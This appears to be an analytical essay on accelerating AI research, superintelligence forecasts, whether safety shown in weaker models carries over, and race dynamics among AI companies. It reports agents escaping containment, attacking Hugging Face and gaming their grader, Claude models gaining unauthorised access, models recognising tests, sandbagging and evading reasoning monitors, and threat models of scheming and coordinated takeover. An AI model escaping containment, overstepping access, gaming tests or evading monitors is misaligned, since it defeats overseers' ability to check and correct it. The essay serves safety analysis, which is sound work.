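Ord's main contribution is his analysis of the generation time, meaning how long each cycle of self-improvement takes. He illustrates it with a toy model published by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If AI supplied the labour that doubles computing speed, and the first doubling took two years, the next would take one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. But if no generation could take less than three months, growth would settle at four doublings a year, a sixteenfold increase. Ord proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless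 the generation time falls rapidly towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that the generation time can fall that way.

Growth can still be faster than exponential even if each generation takes the same time, as long as each improves on the last by a larger factor. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of the current capability, so capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If every generation takes six months, this takes two years. Developers would have the same six months to test each system, but the last one would be 43 times as capable as the one they had just tested.

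### AI's present share of AI research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives figures from inside the company. Until June, its AI agents ran for fewer hours than its research staff worked. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. The company said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

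The agents still needed a lot of help. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. OpenAI's November follow-up to *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by October agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided, up from 23% in March. Their abilities were uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they failed 75% of complex programming tasks in the software that runs finished models.

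These figures measure activity more than progress. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds that usage is growing far faster than anyone believes AI itself is improving. OpenAI similarly says that research as a whole probably won't keep pace with these measures, because compute and the tasks that are hardest to automate will limit it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closer to measuring progress itself. Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. They estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, measured on an index that combines many benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable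 ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work.

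METR's estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration is the most disputed figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli objects that a company whose researchers became more productive would have strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments. Once he allows for this, AI's share falls below half. AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one by METR's estimate, but to less than 1.45 times by Tadepalli's.

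Progress has also sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best scores on a similar index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when developers started training models to reason at length. METR's baseline begins at about that time, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one and needs a separate explanation. But a doubled pace doesn't show whether *r* is above 1. If AI took over half of the work and did it instantly, the pace would double once and then stay constant.

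In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from better algorithms rather than bigger training runs. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, less than outsiders had tended to estimate. The importance of algorithms favours the software loop, since AI can work on them without waiting for new chips. But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports Tadepalli's view of what limits the loop.

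### When superintelligence might arrive

METR's assessment had a large effect on forecasts. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published the AI Futures Project's new dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is close to superintelligence, which would require AI to be *far* better than the experts.

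In August, the member of the group who expected the superhuman researcher soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. His version of the group's model put the chance that AI would produce a 1.7-fold speed-up by November at under 4%.

The group estimated the date in several ways. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, with no further help from automation, gives the second half of 2027. Extending what Anthropic has published about how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027, or later if the runs must also match a smaller speed-up in May.

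Most of these methods rely on data from one company over one year, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Tadepalli is right, the February date loses most of its support. The straight-line forecast is more robust because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue, whatever caused it.

The group's earlier forecasts have missed in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, has AI taking over AI research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, which they later revised to about 75%. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the expected date for full automation of coding more than a year earlier in three months. The August forecast barely changed, while the November one jumped. Because these dates shift so much, they are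 a poor basis for a plan that depends on their accuracy.

Other forecasters have been more cautious. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and add that estimated timelines have shortened quickly since. AI companies' leaders now sound closer to the AI Futures Project. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned in September that the acceleration was creating new dangers and called on companies to slow down, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

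### If progress is fast but not explosive

If Thorstad is right and no explosion happens, some of the danger goes away. A company a few months ahead would probably not gain a decisive advantage, and people would see many intermediate systems before a superintelligence. If progress actually slowed, as in the first row of the table, they would have years to study each system, and there would be little reason to slow progress further. The claim that extinction is the expected outcome would be harder to defend.

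But progress can be too fast without exploding. Suppose a serious fault appears in today's AI systems, and people could no longer correct it once systems reach a level that is two years away at the old pace. If finding and fixing the fault takes 18 months, they finish with six months to spare. If the pace doubles, systems reach that level in one year and the fix comes six months too late. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's pace of progress has already doubled. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps scaling without an agreement to slow down. That would be ten times the normal pace, even without an explosion.

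In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, using a lasting network of hijacked computers. His argument depends only on AI continuing to improve at about its current rate for a year.

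AI could also speed up the repairs. One of OpenAI's stated reasons for automating research is that an automated researcher could also work on safety. If AI cut the 18 months in the example to nine, people would again finish in time, with three months to spare. AI might well speed up work this much on problems with a clear test of success, like the benchmark tasks on which METR measured the acceleration. It is less likely to help as much with finding out whether a model has become honest or has only learned what its grader checks. Courts, legislatures and the public will not deliberate twice as fast. OpenAI says it cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

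Ord worries that a misaligned AI could corrupt its successors. This could happen even without an explosion, if AI does enough of the research that people stop following the details. When people at OpenAI step in to help an agent finish a task, they also see what it has been doing, and they will step in less often as agents improve. Kaplan says developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants legal speed limits to prevent it. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

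## Whether safety shown in weaker systems carries over to stronger ones

METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but people could still switch those models off. It is harder to determine how much anyone can infer from such models about a later one that could take control if it tried.

Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from failures. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air, killing everyone on board. Investigators traced the fault to metal fatigue by pressurising another Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it split, and manufacturers designed later airliners to avoid the problem. The Comet's maker had tested a section for fatigue beforehand, but nobody realised until the crashes that an earlier strength test had made that section's metal more resistant. The section therefore lasted many times longer than the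 aircraft in service.

### The first critical try

Some writers argue that developers could not learn this way from an AI able to take control, because it would have to be safe the first time. Carlsmith examines the argument in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He defines the critical moment as the point when an AI first has a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries. The argument has four premises:

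1. Developers will at some point build an AI that could take control.
2. All their earlier tests were on AIs that could not.
3. Good behaviour in AIs that could not take control is weak evidence about one that can.
4. If that AI does try, people will have no chance to correct the mistake.

Two of these claims are true more or less by definition. All AIs before the first one able to take control are unable to do so, and people cannot correct an AI that has taken control. Whether anyone will build such an AI is an empirical question. So is whether good behaviour in earlier AIs is weak evidence that it would behave well, and most of the disagreement is about this second question.

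Carlsmith points out that being unable to learn from a failure is not alarming in itself. Someone who sips from a new bottle of water could not learn from being fatally poisoned, but poison is so unlikely that this doesn't matter. People sometimes get very difficult things right the first time, such as the moon landing, by practising in safer conditions that are similar enough to the real ones. The worry must therefore be that AI developers cannot create safe conditions similar enough to the real ones.

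One reason for thinking so is that a scheming AI, unlike a lunar lander, has a reason to pass its tests, so its behaviour might change just when testing stops being safe. Developers also may not know which model is the first that could take control, whereas the astronauts knew which day they were landing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

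The argument shows that some evidence of safety will be missing, not that the AI will be unsafe. If alignment turns out to be easy, the first try will succeed even though nobody could have been sure beforehand. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but rejects Yudkowsky's case for putting its probability above 98%. To justify a probability close to that figure, he needs a separate reason to expect training to produce the wrong goals. The case against haste requires only that the evidence is missing now and that more time would supply some of it.

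### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately teamed up during a test, escaped their contained environment, and attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears what an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do, and he thinks every leading AI company should act as if the incident had happened to it.

Six months before the incident, researchers had documented cheating that mostly involved single agents tampering with their own tests. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, thinks the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover. She thinks that after another jump of that size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and she expected them to be capable of it within about six months. She also fears there may not be another warning this clear, because these agents had put little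 effort into hiding from people and later ones could hide much better.

"More than halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. Her forecast about hidden operations is more useful, because investigators can check it, and it describes something well short of a takeover.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also calls the incident a "warning shot", but gives several reasons not to conclude too much from it. The models had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. In a test OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Some agents also refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) adds that the agents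 rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer, which is closer to reward-seeking than to scheming.

The incident is therefore weak evidence that today's models are planning to seize power, but better evidence that safety measures can fail to carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI had tested and validated its containment, yet the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's hundredfold figure likewise describes only how well the usual setup restrains this model, and it may not hold for a more capable one.

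People also have to notice a failure before they can learn from it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. One OpenAI team had seen early signs in late May, but those leading the response to a related problem in early July did not understand how serious the signs were. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in.

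Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as severe. That is reassuring about how often such incidents happen, but less so about what the models would do if they had more opportunities.

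People disagree about how far the models are to blame. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays campaigner Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress the incidents resulted from the faulty setup and were not evidence of misaligned goals, and that it later retracted this. Amodei replied that the company could have handled the matter better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames both its own security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in reports on earlier models. In this case, evidence from earlier models did carry over, but Anthropic had not managed to fix the faults.

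### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell a test from a real situation, its good behaviour in the test may not carry over to its own real use, let alone to a stronger model. Schoen and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about a set of rules against deception before it acted. Its rate of covert actions, such as lying or secretly underperforming, fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 kinds of test. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in a test. When the researchers altered that reasoning, the model took fewer covert actions if it thought it was in a test and more if it did not. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model getting better at recognising tests.

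A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *f* be the share of real opportunities in which a model would misbehave, and *q* the share of tests that it recognises. In the worst case, the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, so the failure rate that testers observe is

(1 − *q*) × *f*.

Suppose a model passes all 300 tests it is given. If it never recognises a test, the testers can be 95% confident that *f* is below about 1%. If it recognises nine tests in ten, they can be that confident only that *f* is below about 10%. If it recognises 99 in a hundred, the 300 passes rule out nothing. More testing would help in principle, but the number of tests needed is proportional to 1/(1 − *q*).

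OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. In a test based on the July incident, OpenAI found that Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

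But Astra's outputs also mentioned being tested much more often than Sol's, according to the newsletter Transformer. Apollo Research, which tested Astra before its release, concluded that its low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". A well-behaved model and a model that is good at recognising tests would get much the same results on Apollo's tests. The improvement may still be real, since OpenAI changed much about the model's training.

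Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Claude may have been more willing to break into other organisations' systems because its testers had told it that none of the systems were real. A developer therefore cannot just add a safety margin to test results, on the assumption that a model will always behave worse in real use.

Another way to check a model is to read its written reasoning, and OpenAI relies heavily on this. The company found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, Sol, to write down incriminating thoughts and better at controlling what it writes. When testers told Astra to underperform without being noticed, it succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides coded messages in ordinary text, and it stresses that the model evaded its monitors mainly when told to. Still, reading the written reasoning works less well as a check on Astra than it did on Sol.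 The two models were released within the same year, and a superintelligence would differ from both far more than they differ from each other.

Developers have some ways around the problem. Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed about its grader instead of trying to disguise the test. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity, or use records of ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. But a model seldom has a chance to seize power during ordinary work, so these records cannot directly show what it would do with one.

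### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Companies already rely on evidence from weaker models when they decide that a new one is safe enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models was low. It based this partly on the claim that experience with earlier Anthropic models made severe, hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. It also listed limitations, including that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as developers scale it up, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believed.

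METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing from the review.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

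METR's finding is good news about the summer's models, but it is weak evidence about their successors. If a model is safe because its character is good, there is some reason to hope that a successor trained in the same way will be safe too, but there is no such reason if the model is safe because it cannot do much damage and its successor is more capable. The finding suggests that the evidence for safety so far is mostly evidence of inability, which makes it the clearest support from outside the companies for the first-critical-try argument.

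An earlier review gives the other side some support. METR (2026), assessing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, said it would have been less confident that the risk was low if the model had not already been in public use for some time. METR also warned that the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. Public use avoids some of this weakness because customers are not testing the model and bring it problems that no tester thought of.

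### Whether AI can do the safety research

If AI could do alignment research, developers might learn much more from each model before building the next. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this idea in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

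People had already described these failures and could measure them, so an agent could try a method, see whether the score improved and try again. This kind of trial and error can be very fast when computers do both the trying and the measuring. But no one can score an attempt to stop a model that could succeed in taking over, so someone has to judge in advance whether the method is likely to work. The methods would also have to carry over from small models to much larger ones.

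AI is much worse at that kind of judgement. *TASTE*, published the same month by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could choose the better of two safety research proposals. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, coin tosses would do at least as well as that model about one time in 25. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to chance and another scored below it. Models improved enormously at mathematics over the same months, so these results give no sign that judgement about safety research improves along with other abilities.

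The human figure is not very high either. Experts can disagree about which research is promising, and some of a model's "mistakes" may be reasonable opinions. But if neither people nor AIs can reliably judge a proposal, AI that produces proposals a hundred times faster may mostly add to the number waiting to be judged. Developers would also need to know that the AI doing the research was not shaping the results to suit itself. This would be fairly easy to check for a method that lowers a measured rate of lying, but much harder for an argument that a superintelligence would be safe.

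### Whether each model is a rehearsal for the next

The best reply to the first-critical-try argument is that capability rises in steps. Developers can practice on each model before building a slightly more capable one, and the first AI able to take control will closely resemble one that almost could. After July, for example, OpenAI studied what had gone wrong, changed its training, and reported that Astra did far better on a test based on what the company had learned.

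Amodei thinks researchers have only recently been able to learn much about alignment from existing models. Slowing down in 2023 to study it, he says, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. But if studying the models of 2023 would have taught researchers so little about those of 2026, studying today's may teach them little about a superintelligence, unless they also study enough of the models in between.

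Safety work on weaker models is more likely to carry over when capability grows in small steps. Suppose ten new kinds of fault will appear between today's models and the first one able to take control. Each is equally likely to appear at any step, and developers notice and fix every fault before the next step. If there are only two steps, about five faults will first appear in the model able to take control. With ten steps, the average is one, and the chance of at least one is still about 65%. With a hundred steps, that chance falls to about 10%. These are chances of a new fault, not of catastrophe, since many faults would not be fatal. But they show why fixing faults in weaker models can help a lot without being enough, and why a jump in capability from one release to the next is dangerous even if the average pace is acceptable.

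The calculation assumes that faults appear gradually as capability increases, but scheming might not. An AI that was waiting until it could win would behave well until the last step, however many steps there were. Developers would therefore learn about other kinds of fault from rehearsals, but not about the worst kind.

But such an AI might not be able to wait. A model that wants power for its own goals will probably lose its opportunity when the company replaces it a few months later, so it might act even on a small chance of success. Some AIs would also overestimate their chances, and people would learn from the early attempts that failed. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to hurry, so whether successive models share goals may matter as much as how capable they are.

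People could also try to avoid ever facing a first critical try. Carlsmith thinks they should aim for a world in which no single AI could ever take over, because people, institutions and other technologies remain strong enough to stop it. But stopping a superintelligent hacker might require another superintelligence, and watching over an AI that nobody understands might require a third. These AIs might be able to take over together if they coordinated. People could try to keep them from communicating, but Carlsmith doubts that this would work for highly superintelligent ones. It is discouraging that the July agents cooperated even though they were supposed to be isolated. However, they also got in one another's way, and some refused to join, so AIs do not automatically act as a single party.

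People might lose control through the combined effect of many AIs each grabbing some power, even if the AIs don't coordinate. Timing matters a great deal. Carlsmith notes that if two AIs escape six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets out, but if they escape within days of each other, people may have to deal with both at once.

Time also matters for rehearsals, because a lesson helps only if people learn it before the next model arrives. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident and began changing its safeguards within weeks. It published its full account on 26 August, the same day the outside investigators published theirs, and released Astra eight days later.

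## Why competition leads to too little care

OpenAI released Astra eight days after it published its account of the July attack. The company might have learned more by waiting longer, but a company that waits loses customers and some of its lead, while nearly all the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe goes to other people. In economics, an externality is an effect of a decision on people who have no part in it. The usual example is a factory that pollutes a river, and a company that takes a chance with everyone's future is an extreme case.

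Rough figures suggest that an AI company's owners have far less money at stake in a catastrophe than the public's lives are worth. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, or $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, reports that Anthropic's value could approach $2 trillion when it goes public. A 1% chance of losing all of that is an average loss of $20 billion for the owners, less than a tenth of 1% of the $34 trillion for Americans alone. If taking the risk raised the company's value by 2%, its owners would come out ahead financially.

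A company's executives and engineers would die in an extinction too, which gives them a reason for care that a polluter living upstream lacks. But their own deaths would be a tiny part of the harm, and their reason for care disappears if they believe a rival will take the same risk whatever they do, because holding back would then mean giving up the rewards without becoming any safer. Lawsuits discourage ordinary pollution but would do little to discourage risking extinction, because no court would be left to award damages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that even for lesser harms, companies have less incentive to invest in safety when the damage is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

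### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Here *e* is "enmity", which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

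Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average. Or it can overtake the leader by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. That is then its chance of success, so overtaking is worth about *s* − *d*. It pays to overtake if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > *d*/*e*.

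The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. With enmity of 1, it chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could be completely safe with the same lead and technology.

A team that sincerely believes its rivals would misuse AI will hate to lose, just as a greedy or spiteful team would. Its *e* will therefore be high, and in this model its belief makes a disaster more likely.

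Armstrong and colleagues then let any number of teams, *n*, draw their capabilities at random between 0 and µ. A larger µ means that skill matters more in the race and cutting corners matters less. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = µ/(*en*), again with a maximum of 1. With *e* = 1 and µ = 3, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
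|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own | 15% | 50% |
| Everyone's | 30% | 54% |

In this setting, a disaster becomes more likely as more teams compete and as they learn more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind.

As an exception to the first pattern, extra teams reduce the risk when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at one half and µ at 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about capabilities, but knowing everyone's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own if enmity and µ are both low.

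The model is very simple. Each team chooses its level of care once and cannot respond to what the others do, and care always slows a team down.

### How much a race adds to the risk

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer model in which companies divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies split the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

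An example with invented figures shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose a company would gain 10 from winning and lose 20 in a catastrophe. If it stays out, its rivals race anyway with a 30% chance of catastrophe, so it expects to lose 6. If it joins, the chance of catastrophe rises to 32%, but it wins one time in four when there is no catastrophe, so it expects to lose only 4.7. The company does better by joining, although all the companies would be better off if nobody raced. An executive can therefore warn about AI while building it without being a hypocrite. In a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, Dziuda likewise explains that companies race "because other firms are racing".

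Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates the externality from the contest for the prize. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any company destroys every company's stake, but each counts only its own loss. A company that is racing accepts one more month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard, meaning the monthly risks added up, by at least

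*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's figures for three companies, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so a month of delay must lower the hazard by about 8.3%. Under a common rule it would have to lower the hazard by only 0.25%, because no company could gain on the others by hurrying. The results differ enormously:

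| Arrangement | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies, speed does not affect who wins | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, and removing the externality alone lowers it to 33%. The two reinforce each other because a company that ignores most of the harm its speed causes will take larger risks for the same prize.

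These figures illustrate a scenario and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that racing companies would put half their computing power into research. The model is therefore not evidence that real companies race this hard. It also assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time, which is one of the things people arguing against haste have to establish. Without that assumption, nobody in the model would slow down, even under a common rule.

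Even the common rule would not fully protect the public, because it maximises only the companies' expected earnings. A merger would have the same defect, and would also lose some of the benefits that OpenAI sees in competition, such as giving people a choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

Gan's model also suggests that companies would partly offset any improvement in safety by going faster. If safety research produced knowledge 25% faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if companies kept to their old speed. But racing companies would speed up, so it would fall only to 66%.

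### When competition does not reward haste

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. A philosophy teacher's blog post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, rejects the comparison. Whether it fits depends partly on how dangerous racing is. Suppose two careful companies earn 3 each, and a company racing against a careful one earns 4, or nothing if it causes a catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is *p*, racing against a careful company earns more on average only when 4(1 − *p*) > 3, or when *p* is below 25%. Above 25%, each company prefers to be careful as long as the other is. But if careful companies earn nothing against a racing rival, each will still race when it expects the other to.

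Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, prove a more general version for two companies that can change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leader's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed rate as alignment research and institutions improve. If the hazard beyond the threshold is low, racing is the only equilibrium, and if it is moderate, both racing and pacing are equilibria. If it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium, and a company that gets ahead eventually pauses until the safety threshold or its rival catches up, because going further would endanger its own future profits.

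A greater danger can make companies more careful without anyone forcing them, but only if they recognise it. A company that thinks the danger is low will race even when pacing would serve its interests. When the danger is in the middle range, a company will also race if it expects its rival to.

Unlike Armstrong and colleagues, Fudenberg and Koh conclude that secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a company that can hide a new model for a while before deploying it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. In the older model, teams could use information only to decide how much risk to take. In the newer one, companies can also respond to a rival's sprint by sprinting themselves, and expecting that response can deter both from starting. Real AI companies watch and respond to each other for years, so the newer model seems the better guide to whether they should be open about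 their capabilities.

Gan finds that complete openness would have a still larger effect. If every company published its capability findings immediately, each company's research would advance all of them equally, so none could get ahead. They would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

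In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner. But when there are few competitors, it can also make AGI safer, because each company can do more safety work alongside its work on capabilities.

Companies also sacrifice less by taking care when safety helps sell the product. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other businesses. Unsafe models cost those businesses money, so the supplier can charge more for a safer one, and competition among the businesses generally raises the supplier's investment in safety. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the penalty that safety imposes on a team's score is only a fraction *t* of what it was before, so the score is *c* − *ts*. The same steps then give the leader a safety level of *d*/(*te*).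 With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, halving the penalty raises the level from 0.2 to 0.4, and cutting it to a fifth makes the leader completely safe.

Customers pay mainly for safety features that protect them. A bank will pay extra for a model that does not leak its data, but it has little reason to pay extra for one that is less likely to help cause a catastrophe in three years, because one bank's choice hardly changes that risk. The market therefore rewards safety work most when it also makes a model more reliable.

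### How people behave in a race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment with 338 people that tested whether players respond to race pressure as these models assume. Each player was paired with another and chose between safe and unsafe development each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more immediately, but it raised that player's chance of a setback at the end, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

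The opponent's last move was the best predictor of unsafe play. After an opponent chose unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same nearly doubled. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, although this result was less robust. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

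These patterns come from analyses not planned in advance, and the stakes were very different from those an AI company faces. The risk also fell on the player who took it, so the experiment did not test the externality. But it suggests that people in a race can neglect even a danger to themselves, so a high hazard may not be enough to keep companies careful.

### Evidence from inside AI companies

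In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years working there and at OpenAI. Nolan reports that he wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as responsible. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, adds that he thought both companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety.

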